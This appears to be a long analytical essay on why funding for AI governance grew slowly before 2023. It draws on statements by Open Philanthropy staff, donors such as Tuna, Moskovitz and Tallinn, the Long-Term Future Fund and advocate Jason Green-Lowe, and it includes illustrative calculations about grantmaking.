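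### Founders and the cost of finding them

In a late 2025 advertisement for Coefficient Giving, Muehlhauser described what a small staff could not do. He wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received no promising applications for them. His examples included policy advice and advocacy in neglected countries, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology for checking that countries comply with AI treaties.

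Muehlhauser's remedy is active grantmaking, in which staff work out what organisation would fill a gap, search for a suitable founder, and persuade that person to take the money and build it, adapting the plan to the founder's strengths. He thought his team had done this several times with great success, though it took a lot of staff time. He was advertising for a recruiter who would work only on finding founders. By May 2026, the AI teams had closed an open call for proposals so that staff would have more time for this work.

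The lack of applications is therefore ambiguous evidence about how much there was to fund before 2023. A funder that waits for proposals in a young field will receive few and may conclude that there is little to fund, when a larger staff could have gone looking for projects. Muehlhauser has not applied this reasoning to his own programme's work before 2023, but it follows naturally from his wish that he had hired by 2021.

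A reader of the May 2026 post, who had sometimes done grantmaking for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, raised a good objection to the idea that grantmaking needs so many specialists. The fund hires community members for a month or two, some without long experience in AI safety, and they direct millions of dollars based on the common-sense view that a group is good and short of money. If this method works, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop using it.

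Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, nearly all of that fund's grants went to people who had applied, whereas his own recruits would mostly do active grantmaking. The distinction is fair, and the small sums the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for governance groups in late 2022 lend it some support. Temporary assessors could have helped Open Philanthropy give existing groups more money sooner, but they probably would not have led to many new policy groups.

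Muehlhauser has also said that money wasn't the limit in one part of AI governance. Around the end of 2024, he wrote under the username lukeprog that his team had searched for years for groups on the political right that could work on catastrophic risks from AI. It had found only a few that met its bar, though millions of dollars, and maybe tens of millions, were available. Good Ventures had said that it was not the right funder for some advocacy of this kind, but other donors had stepped in. A critic in the discussion replied that the team had not met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Both claims are hard to test from outside, because the team would find few suitable groups whether few existed or it didn't know the right people.

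## Judgments by other funders and donors

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donors, talk more about how long they took to see the danger of AI than about how fast their grants went out. Jaan Tallinn, the other large donor still active from those years, saw the danger much earlier but gave governance groups little through his main fund. These histories make it hard to explain the pace of governance funding by what donors believed.

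### Late converts

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), Tuna described how she changed her mind about AI safety. For most of her time as a philanthropist, she cared most about global health. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but "didn't fully feel the urgency" that they did. When the grants began in 2015, most people thought the risks were speculative, and they seemed far off. She was persuaded by watching AI improve year after year and by trusting the colleagues who knew most about it, rather than by any single argument. She regretted delay on lead poisoning but gave AI as an example of donors letting their staff act early. She praised the early start and didn't discuss whether the later grants were large enough.

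Moskovitz is harder on himself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, published in October 2025, he recalled dismissing the danger as science fiction when he began investing in AI in 2012. Even around the time of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, he thought such systems would never scale because they couldn't do maths. He later reviewed his old statements and found he had been "totally wrong". By 2025 he expected very capable AI soon, and he had stepped down as chief executive of his software company, Asana, partly to spend more time on the problem.

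These doubts didn't stop the largest grants. The $30 million grant to OpenAI dates from 2017 and the first $55 million to CSET from 2019, when one of the two donors still expected language models to stall. Tuna said the grants went ahead because the couple relied on staff they trusted, which fits the wide discretion that programme officers had at the time. Donors can still slow a programme without refusing any grants, if staff sense that they are lukewarm and propose less. Moskovitz recalled that he sometimes disagreed with the programme officers and had no time to pursue the argument. He didn't say whether he had wanted them to do more or less.

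Moskovitz was blunter about results. He told the interviewer that Open Philanthropy had been involved in the controls on chip exports, but that most of its work on regulation had failed to make progress. Muehlhauser also counts those controls as progress, so they differ mainly on how much else has been achieved. Moskovitz had a reason to play down effective altruists' achievements, because he was answering a critic who thought they had already had too much influence on Washington.

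### When money felt unlimited

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that the foundation would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. According to the post, Open Philanthropy had historically focused on finding enough outstanding opportunities to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, and had come much closer to meeting them over the last couple of years. So until about 2022, the donors were prepared to give more, across all causes, than the staff could find good uses for. That weakens the charge that governance grants stayed small because the donors kept the budget small, but it doesn't settle whether the staff looked hard enough for opportunities or used the right standard to judge them.

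In the discussion below the announcement, Moskovitz regretted having taken on too much. He wrote that capital had "felt ~infinite" and that they had assumed everything else, such as energy, attention and political influence, was unlimited too. He now thought these were scarcer than money. He added that in an "expansionary mindset" he had failed to foresee the demands on them, and had deferred for a long time, until it became too much.

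An invented example shows why a shortage of attention changes what a funder buys. Suppose a new policy group needs $200,000 and would do 10 units of good, while an established institute needs $5 million and would do 60, and that each takes the same amount of somebody's time to assess and stand behind. Per million dollars,

new group: 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 units
institute: 60 ÷ 5 = 12 units,

so a funder short of money backs the new group. A funder short of time compares 10 units with 60 and backs the institute. On Moskovitz's account the donors were not yet counting their own attention before 2023, so it can't explain the slow growth of governance funding in those years. The programme officers' time was another matter. If it was scarce in 2019 and 2021, the same arithmetic helps to explain why a few million dollars went to new groups while CSET and OpenAI took about nine-tenths of the total.

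### A field with one large donor

Moskovitz did express one regret about lost time, over the failure to bring in other donors. When the FTX Future Fund appeared, he felt that a field with several funders was forming. After FTX collapsed, he became "quite fixated" on bringing in other donors again. He agreed that they had recently lost valuable time and energy, and accepted much of the responsibility.

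He was replying to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to support his efforts to widen the pool of funders and had repeatedly discouraged him from working on them. His examples were the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, a later programme meant to let donors other than Tallinn use the same method of choosing grants. Another participant found the complaint odd, because Tallinn was already funding the scheme and Open Philanthropy's money would only have made it another way for Open Philanthropy to distribute its own funds. Habryka answered that he had asked for development and running costs, so that new donors would have something to join. Much of the discouragement he described came from casual conversations with staff and people close to them, which outsiders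 can't check. His request for Lightspeed funding, which Open Philanthropy refused, dates from about spring 2023, but his complaint about the Survival and Flourishing Fund concerns the years before ChatGPT.

How much did the concentration cost? Suppose that each funder, judging independently, has a 30% chance of backing a good but unfamiliar policy group. The chance that at least one of n funders does so is

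1 − 0.7^n,

which is 30% for one funder, 51% for two and 66% for three. But the same formula applies to projects that would do harm. If each funder has a 10% chance of backing one by mistake, the chance that somebody does rises from 10% with one funder to 27% with three. A participant in the 2024 discussion made this objection without the numbers: a field with many funders loses the ability to hold back support for things that might damage everyone in it, and the writer thought FTX's rapid spending had done exactly that. For anyone who shared Muehlhauser's worry in 2020 about policies that might backfire, having a single cautious funder had advantages. In practice the funders also knew one another and consulted the same people, so a second or third would have changed both probabilities by less than the formula implies.

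The donors have since moved towards Habryka's position. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists separate sums from Tallinn and Moskovitz for its 2026 round. One grant supports Apollo Research's work on governance and on AI systems that scheme against their users.

The Future Fund's former staff made grants for only nine months, in 2022, which is a short period for judging their pace. Their resignation letter was about the fund's unpaid grants.

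### Tallinn, who believed early

According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in March 2009 turned Tallinn from a sceptic into one of the first rich technologists to treat AI as a threat to humanity's survival. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), he said that things had mostly gone very well since he became involved. His chief evidence was that people could now discuss AI safety in public without becoming outcasts.

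By April 2023 he was much more pessimistic. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor. He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, and his plan was to invest in AI companies, including DeepMind and Anthropic, so that his money would displace money that "doesn't care" and he could steer them towards safety. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded did not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, organised by the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded. By then he thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models.

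Tallinn's verdict is about direction, and about investments rather than grants, but it is relevant to the governance record because Open Philanthropy's donors made a similar bet. TIME's *Cari Tuna* (2024) describes the 2017 grant to OpenAI and the couple's 2021 investment in Anthropic as results of the same drive to engage with leading companies. Tallinn had argued for putting Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board, as someone who shared his worries. Moskovitz has also grown uneasy. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that he fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, and that he has worried publicly about the speed of Anthropic's progress.

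The evidence on Plan A has since become less one-sided. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Tallinn called Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model the first serious counterexample to his belief that companies won't restrain themselves. But he had played no direct part in the decision. As Anthropic's board grew, he said, each stakeholder had less influence. If early investors can't take credit for the restraint, it is only weak evidence that investing works as a way of governing AI.

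Tallinn's grants help test whether early belief in the danger would have produced more money for governance. He had accepted the danger for thirteen years when the Survival and Flourishing Fund made its recommendations in late 2022, but governance groups still received very little. Good Ventures, whose donors accepted it late, had by then paid for CSET. The comparison is rough because Tallinn also gave outside the fund, but it suggests that the choice of recommenders or programme officers, and those people's opinion of policy work, mattered more than how worried the donor was.

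His recent statements look forward. Tallinn (2025), in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, reported $51 million of grants for 2024, the last year of a five-year pledge. He had set that year's minimum at 20,000 times the lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or

20,000 × $2,100 = $42 million.

A formula like that ties a donor's promise to a market unrelated to how many good projects need money. If the price had been half as high, the minimum would have been too. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for spending the rest in time, Tallinn said no. He wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on.

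Smaller sums were easier to place. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, the fund's 2024 round aimed to give $5 million to $15 million, gave over $19 million, and still left gaps. The fund published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had had another $5 million or $10 million. A donor can easily know where the next $10 million should go without knowing how to spend a much larger sum. Critics who say that funders should have spent faster tend to be thinking about the next $10 million, while the funders are often deciding what to do with the larger sum.

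### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers closed it in August 2026, and its outgoing head explained why in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. When the fund started in 2017, few others funded AI safety. By 2026 many had set up large programmes, and the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The post contains no complaint that the fund moved too slowly before 2023, but two of its explanations are relevant to why grants do or don't happen.

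One obstacle was legal. The fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and some of the grants its head most wanted to make were awkward for a charity: grants to individuals, to companies, or for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These grants took far more time than their size warranted, and the head gradually began to decide what the fund would consider based on what the charity could handle. No other funder discussed here mentions this obstacle. It would affect policy groups most, but the head gave no dates, so it may not have been strong in 2020 or 2021.

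Coefficient Giving and the fund's head also disagreed about staff. Coefficient Giving holds that it needs many more grantmakers. The fund's head doubted that "evaluator hours" were the main obstacle to spending billions well, and thought few people were able to notice important ideas that others underrate and then act on them. On this view, full-time grantmakers spend too little time building organisations or doing research to develop that judgment, so the fund had relied on people who did such work and made grants on the side. The fund's own history weakens this argument, because its part-time managers had little time for the fund, and considering an unfamiliar policy proposal carefully takes hours.

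EA Funds, which ran the old fund, has taken the opposite approach with its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team and takes applications at any time. EA Funds wants it to make early, fast grants, mostly under $150,000, and to expect many of them to fail. It argues that a great deal of money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it, because there are plenty of courses and fellowships to train people but much less help for anyone who wants to start something. EA Funds credits the old fund with giving many organisations their first grant, so its argument is a judgment on what earlier money from all funders did and did not build, rather than an admission that the old fund failed.

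The new fund and Muehlhauser's team both want more founders but disagree about how to get them. Muehlhauser relies on active grantmaking. EA Funds thinks the number of people who try depends partly on how costly it is to try, and that a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens. It also expects open applications to turn up projects that no funder had thought of. If EA Funds is right, a fast and forgiving small-grants programme could have produced more policy groups before 2023, even without more specialist staff. The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to such a programme. Few of the governance institutions that mattered in 2023 seem to have started with its grants, but it also had very little money.

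### The limits they name

| Speaker and source | Date | What the statement covers | Limit named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna, to Stanford PACS | 2026 | Her own view of AI since 2015 | Urgency she did not yet feel |
| Moskovitz, in *An update from Good Ventures* | June 2024 | Giving in all causes, mostly from 2022 | Attention; too few other donors |
| Moskovitz, to Stratechery | October 2025 | His own view of AI since 2012 | Disbelief that AI would scale |
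| Tallinn, to Semafor | April 2023 | Investments in AI companies | Companies' unwillingness to act in public |
| Tallinn | April 2025 | Future giving | Knowing what to spend on |
| Outgoing head, in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* | August 2026 | Recent and future grants | Judgment; legal friction |

None of the speakers in the table attributes slow governance funding before 2023 to a shortage of money or a shortage of applications, though Open Philanthropy staff often mention the latter. The speakers may leave it out only because donors rarely know about proposals that were never submitted.

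Several recent statements that sound like verdicts are appeals for the future. Tallinn told Hsu that the world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and almost certainly less than $1 billion on AI safety. He was describing everyone's spending in 2026, so the comparison doesn't show what he thinks of his own in 2021. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings, including Anthropic's, which took place on 19 November. Like Berger, anyone raising money in the months before that listing had prospective donors to consider.

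Longview Philanthropy also appealed for donations to its Emerging Challenges Fund, which it is closing, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. In that appeal, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview explained that it sends reports on its private funds only to their donors, so that it can back riskier or confidential projects. Outsiders therefore can't compare what those funds did with what Longview says about them.

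### Foundations with other aims

General foundations such as Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and McGovern have often approached AI through the harms it already causes, so any judgment they made about pace would concern work on those harms rather than on possible catastrophes. This difference comes from what they think AI threatens, not from reluctance to fund work on catastrophe, since MacArthur had helped pay for the 1991 task force on Soviet warheads.

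People who share those foundations' priorities tend to criticize Open Philanthropy for funding the wrong things rather than for moving slowly. TIME reported in 2024 that Open Philanthropy's grants had drawn scrutiny for targeting the most extreme dangers over present ones such as bias. By then roughly $400 million of the $3 billion it had given, about 13%, had gone to AI. Tuna replied by email that "Today's AI biases foreshadow tomorrow's critical risks." She treats the two concerns as one, and research on how AI systems work may well serve both. Her answer is less convincing for policy, because a law against biased hiring software and a rule about dangerous training runs need different experts and often different allies.

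## Whether the money should have built other kinds of capacity

Someone could accept all the funders' explanations for their pace and still think they made a bigger mistake by paying people to study AI policy when the field needed people who could get policies adopted. Jason Green-Lowe argued this in *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts under the username Mass_Driver. He ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a ten-person group in Washington that wrote a model AI safety bill and lobbied Congress for it. His CAIP staff profile, *Jason Green-Lowe*, lists over a decade of work as a product safety litigator and a compliance adviser to nonprofits. He had an obvious interest in the argument, since most of the big funders had turned CAIP down and the first post was partly an appeal for money. By the last post, in June 2025, CAIP could no longer pay its staff.

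### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to estimate that American organisations employed the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1. He left out technical safety researchers, recruiters, government employees and his own staff. Some researchers also talk to officials, but he calculated that if all the researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy, and were half as good at it as professional advocates, the ratio would still be almost 3 to 1. He kept the list of names private because some groups don't want to be known as AI safety organisations, but he offered to show it to people with a particular concern about his method.

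He thinks the ratio is backwards because research helps only indirectly. A law that penalises reckless developers changes their incentives directly. Persuading legislators to pass it is one step removed, drafting it is two, commenting on other people's proposals is three, and general theory is four. He compared researchers to surveyors on a building site. A site with a thousand carpenters benefits from having a surveyor, but if there is only one carpenter, the surveyor should pick up a hammer.

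The argument can be put as a formula. Suppose a field has N people, R of them researchers, and each researcher makes every advocate more effective by a fraction m. The field's total influence is

(N − R) × (1 + mR),

which is greatest when R = (N − 1/m) ÷ 2. That is always less than half of N, however useful the research. If m is 1%, for illustration, Green-Lowe's 258 people would do best with about 79 researchers, and they would have nearly twice the influence they have with 202.

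This argument assumes that research matters only by making advocates more persuasive. Muehlhauser reasons that research also shows them which policies to push for, and a study that settled whether a policy would do harm could be worth more than any number of extra lobbyists. The number of researchers a field needs therefore depends on how much its members still have to learn about what to aim for.

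Green-Lowe's count also excludes people inside government because they aren't supposed to advocate for particular policies, although he ranks them closest to the goal. Scholarships and training programmes are partly meant to put people in government, and when they succeed, those people drop out of his figures.

The numbers are for 2025. Green-Lowe thought the funders were right to concentrate on research a decade earlier, when the field was new. In the fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, he wrote that large lobbying efforts should have begun "a few years ago". Counting back from May 2025, his criticism reaches perhaps a year or two before ChatGPT, and most of it is about what the funders did afterwards.

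### What the 2020 list contains

Sorting the 37 governance grants that Open Philanthropy listed in 2020 by type of recipient can help show whether the imbalance existed earlier. The sorting below is rough, since a think tank may do research, training and advocacy under one grant.

| Kind of recipient | Grants | Over 90% governance | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and their research centres | 11 | 7 | GovAI at Oxford, MIT, Yale |
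| Other research | 4 | 2 | AI Impacts, RAND |
| Bodies that advise or train officials | 12 | 12 | CSET, CNAS, the Wilson Center |
| Careers advice and scholarships | 4 | 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| Groups that campaign | 5 | 0 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Life Institute |
| AI laboratory | 1 | 0 | OpenAI |

The funder made 15 grants for research and 5 to campaigning groups, the same 3 to 1 ratio that Green-Lowe found in 2025. But this ratio overstates the funder's support for campaigning on AI governance. Four of the five campaigning grants went to the Future of Life Institute, and Muehlhauser attributed less than 35% of each to governance. The fifth went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in a year when governance grants totaled under $1 million. Among the 22 grants that were almost wholly for governance, nine were for research and none went to a campaigning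 group. Green-Lowe's complaint about missing advocates therefore applies more strongly to the years before 2021 than his own figures would suggest.

Green-Lowe's complaint that the money went to academic research fits the list of grants less well. The largest class is the twelve grants to bodies that advise or train officials. It includes $55 million for CSET, more than all the other grants on the list combined, excluding OpenAI's. Green-Lowe would probably count most people at these bodies as researchers. He wrote that policy research is a different skill from advocacy even when a Washington think tank does it, and on that view the list has 27 research grants and 5 others. So the two sides differ mainly over whether expert advice to officials counts as a way of getting laws passed.

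The Nunn-Lugar story, with which Muehlhauser opened the 2020 post, partly supports each of these views. Nunn later described the research report's effect on senators as "astounding". But after the briefing Ash Carter stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft the bill, and the senators then built a consensus among their colleagues within about a month. Nunn, Lugar and their aides had already been working on a similar scheme. The foundations had paid for experts who could draft legislation, and the senators they briefed already wanted it. In 2020 Open Philanthropy had begun to pay for the experts, but no senators were looking for an AI bill.

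### How funders judged advocates

Green-Lowe blamed the backgrounds of the people who choose the grants. He went through the staff of five funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found one person with clear experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten with a little. He gave these weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.15, which makes

1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5

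political experts, against the equivalent of 19 people from academic-style research. Since the grants are skewed in much the same way, he concluded that grantmakers favour the work they know.

The match between the two ratios is suggestive, but it would also appear if the funders had good reasons to prefer research and hired people suited to judging it. Green-Lowe inferred bias by ruling out such reasons, so his conclusion depends on his case that the field had finished its basic research. He also surveyed the staff of 2025. Muehlhauser's team had hardly started to grow when most of the early grants went out, so the backgrounds of later recruits can't explain those grants. One grantmaker who read a draft pointed out that publicly criticising staff for their credentials might make it harder to recruit politically experienced people.

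His other explanation was that funders assess proposals without formal criteria. He published their emails turning CAIP down. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also said CAIP's lobbying record didn't clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, which American law allows to lobby much more freely than charities but whose donors get less favourable tax treatment. Longview wrote that it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders admitted that they weren't a Washington insider and deferred mainly to people who were.

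Green-Lowe compared this with the grant rounds for homelessness services he had run for five years, where applicants knew the scoring in advance. A rehousing programme could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance, for example, and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He wanted AI funders to publish similar scoring rules, though he would let them overrule a score if they explained why.

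One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that they feared groups scored on their meetings with Congress would hold many useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund in the world had formalised criteria, but Green-Lowe showed that this was wrong with published examples from ordinary foundations. The Long-Term Future Fund did use numbers itself. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and a grant needed an average above a threshold that had risen from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9. Another manager had once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", where one micro-doom is a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would score 100. When Green-Lowe asked again in 2025, this manager had concluded that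 such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment.

Open Philanthropy's process was more formal than the emails suggest. It published six considerations for governance proposals, including an applicant's track record and awareness of risks, and warned that it weighed them "holistically". Berger says its staff also make and track predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve. But applicants see little of this, which can be costly. Green-Lowe wrote that if he had known in 2023 what results the donors expected, he might have told them he couldn't deliver them on that budget, which would have saved about $2 million.

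A scoring system wouldn't settle the dispute about advocacy, however. A funder can count apartments, but it has to judge how many points a briefing for a senator should earn compared with a paper on model evaluations, and the two sides disagree about that. A scoring system would also have taken staff time. Green-Lowe assumed that Open Philanthropy gives over $100 million a year for AI governance, which he reckoned would support spending at least $600,000 a year on designing criteria. If its giving was $23 million to $30 million, as in 2022, the same method yields roughly $140,000 to $180,000, or about one salary, at a time when the team was turning away work.

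### The difficulty of hiring judges

Green-Lowe thought funders short of staff should obviously hire more people, and pay a headhunter if nobody had time to do the hiring. Habryka, who had long been involved with the Long-Term Future Fund, explained in the comments why the fund had found this hard. Many people will advise a grantmaker or work ten hours a week, but few capable ones want the job full-time. A part-timer takes as long to assess as a full-timer, does perhaps a quarter of the work, and tends to leave sooner. Funders also struggle to offer very competitive salaries, because everyone around nonprofits worries about self-dealing. Another reader had heard from grantmakers that expanding also requires managers, who are even harder to assess.

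Green-Lowe suggested hiring full-time staff from ordinary foundations, who already know how to read budgets and set targets, and leaving technical questions to part-time advisers. He estimated that these staff would cost about a third as much as comparable computer engineers. The idea gets some support from Longview, whose nuclear security specialist had spent a decade making grants at the Carnegie Corporation, and Open Philanthropy itself hired a political expert in April 2025. If the approach would have worked in 2020, Open Philanthropy had partly caused the shortage of experienced candidates that Berger blamed for slow hiring, because it was looking for people who already knew the subject.

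Coefficient Giving's staff have since described the shortage more narrowly. The organisation's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reported that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money is delayed because there are so few advisers. A participant in the discussion that followed wrote that bright young applicants were plentiful, but that there were few people with six or more years' experience who knew AI safety and could manage others and set a strategy. A programme officer from an ordinary foundation would have the management and strategy skills but not the knowledge of AI safety. Green-Lowe's proposal works only if advisers can supply that knowledge, and a funder unsure whether a policy would do good or harm might reasonably want the person making the decision to have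 it.

### What earlier advocates would have asked for

Advocates need something to advocate, and in 2020 Muehlhauser had no list of approved goals. Green-Lowe thought that by 2025 this doubt had become an excuse. The policies he favoured would give a company reasons to consult somebody else before releasing a model that cost a billion dollars to build, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* he put the cost at about $60 million a year for the government and $1 billion for the industry. For the benefit, he valued a life conservatively at $1 million and imagined a 0.1% chance of avoiding a billion deaths:

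0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion.

Numbers like these make the cost of almost any rule look trivial, even if the rule makes things worse. If a rule might also do harm on that scale, its value depends on whether the benefit or the harm is more likely, and for many goals Muehlhauser couldn't say in 2020. Green-Lowe's calculation addresses the objection that regulation is too expensive, but not a funder's fear that it will backfire.

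Green-Lowe did take up one of Muehlhauser's two examples, the worry that American regulation would hand the lead to less careful countries. He argued that companies were unlikely to leave, since they already pay heavily to stay in places like Silicon Valley and their experts would be unlikely to follow them to China. He also quoted Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had called the industry's threats to leave "theater". A reader replied that the lead could shift even if companies stayed, because investment would drift to countries with lighter rules and American cloud companies might serve Chinese models instead of training their own. Green-Lowe accepted that America might lose some influence but thought regulation was still worthwhile. The size of the effect remained unsettled, as it had been in 2020, but both sides could at least describe how the harm would come about.

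A lobbyist funded in 2020 or 2021 would have had little to lobby for. By Green-Lowe's account, Muehlhauser saw no consensus in 2021 even on whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and tentatively endorsed some policies in 2023. The funder therefore had no policies to pay lobbyists to promote until the year governments began asking for them. Even a more confident funder would have struggled with the details. CAIP's own bill identified the riskiest models partly by the computation used to train them, and Green-Lowe conceded that such thresholds can become outdated quickly, which is why the bill created an office to revise them. A threshold chosen in 2020 could have been out of date before a committee considered it.

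Smaller requests would have been safer. In December 2024 Green-Lowe met at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later his group met a Representative who didn't know that people can't simply read off how a large language model reaches its answers. People can explain such things without having settled on a policy, and Muehlhauser had already approved wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure of an AI system as one of his few goals in 2020. So his uncertainty was a good reason not to back a licensing bill then, but a poor reason to have so few people who could talk to legislators.

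Green-Lowe recalled that some people at the time thought it risky even to explain AI to the government, because drawing its attention might lead it to nationalise the industry once it understood how powerful the technology would be. He considered that worry out of date by 2025, since the Pope and Oprah Winfrey were discussing AI and the White House was bound to notice it. The worry may have been more reasonable in 2019, but the government was going to notice eventually, and the fear was no reason to be unprepared when it did.

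### The backlash of 2024

In his March 2025 review, Berger raised the opposite worry, that advocates had pushed too hard. Congress had held much-discussed forums on AI in 2023, but no significant legislation followed in 2024. California's governor vetoed a safety bill that the legislature had passed. A better organised lobby against regulation appeared, and France renamed the next international safety summit the "AI Action Summit" and sidelined safety. Berger wrote that he had not predicted such a strong reaction. He wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" and whether they could have been better prepared for a hostile debate. Oversteps would suggest that there was too much advocacy or that it was careless, while poor preparation would suggest that there was too little.

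Most of the evidence comes from California's SB 1047, which would have protected whistleblowers and required developers to assess a model's risks before deploying it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* describes fierce and nearly uniform opposition from the AI industry, even though the bill targeted disasters that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, written by an opponent and published by From the New World, claims that legislators and regulators in several countries became more optimistic about AI within six months of the bill's introduction, and treats this as a rebuke to a billionaire-funded movement.

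Green-Lowe thought the opposition was coming anyway. Bills take months to pass, and in 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists, more than five for each advocate in his count. Those lobbyists also worked on copyright, electricity and privacy. He argued that the same people would have opposed a bill in any year, and that observers think the bill created the opposition because they see it arrive afterward.

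That is convincing about the companies, but less so about opponents with no regulated product to protect, who were the ones that troubled Berger. In a footnote, he wrote that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential critics, and that opposition from open-source advocates, who want anyone to be able to download and modify AI models, had been damaging. Such critics respond to what a bill says. Somebody who had shown them an early draft might have found wording they could accept, and neither research grants nor louder campaigning would have supplied that skill.

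The bill's supporters also disagreed about whom to recruit. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, by a supporter, says the coalition included a youth movement and a progressive nonprofit whose plan for a public computing cluster became part of the bill. Late in the fight, the youth group signed up more than a hundred members of the actors' union. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, some of the actors dismissed the idea of catastrophe and simply disliked AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues instead that safety advocates have kept too far from ordinary worries such as job loss and surveillance, for fear that these would crowd out catastrophic risks in legislation. In February 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the movement's 2023 methods were obsolete. *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply to Leicht, agreed that advocates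 needed to talk about more than stopping AI from killing everyone.

One reader of Green-Lowe's series argued that safety advocates had simply offered technical proposals to whoever was in power, and had not been clumsy partisans. The Biden administration happened to be in power, and in this reader's view, when it acted on some of the proposals, that was enough to turn Republicans against a cause they had been neutral about. Others thought the hostility was shallow and would pass. Green-Lowe blamed the advocates' choice of an executive order, which needs only one party. He would have insisted on sponsors from both. He also objected that this order would have let companies report that a model looked dangerous and then release it. The first reader defended the order, arguing that having to report bad results gives a company a strong reason to avoid them.

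All of this happened in 2023 and 2024, so it can't show how people would have reacted to more advocacy in 2019. The disputes were about drafting, timing and allies, which suggests that hiring more of the same people would not have been enough. A policy group founded before the surge would have had time to make its mistakes on smaller bills with fewer opponents, but it might just as easily have made the subject partisan sooner.

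### Too much influence, or too little independence

Press reports in 2023 said that people in posts funded by Open Philanthropy had undue influence in Washington. Berger replied that grantees disagreed with one another, and gave the example of two papers on whether AI language models could help somebody make a biological weapon. One found that the models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, reported that current models didn't increase the risk.

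Two groups reached opposite answers about AI and pathogens, which shows that the funder didn't dictate findings. But the critics also worried about the agenda, and both groups spent their time on pathogens rather than, say, biased hiring software. More funders with different priorities, which Berger also wanted, would address that worry better.

Some people close to the field made nearly the opposite criticism. In Open Philanthropy's question session of October 2023, a participant who worked on AI policy said the organisation was biased towards inaction and too anxious to stay on good terms with the AI companies, and suggested that people who wanted strong regulation might do more good elsewhere. A member of the governance team replied that nobody there was happy with the status quo, and that staff had helped find signatories for the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

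Muehlhauser returned to the subject around the end of 2024, in the forum post where he also discussed groups on the political right. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions. He said that several of his team's grantees regularly criticised the companies in official communications, as did many senior employees of other grantees, but he thought such criticism was still too rare. He added that grantees also regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. When some readers doubted this, he gave a list of examples that a colleague had gathered.

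The list was a convenience sample, as Muehlhauser said, so it shows that such criticism occurs, but not that it is common. One reader questioned whether a journalist on the list was a grantee or an employee. Muehlhauser's claim about rules is harder to dismiss, because a funder captured by the companies would have little reason to support people who want to regulate them. But even if the grantees were independent, there could still have been too few of them.

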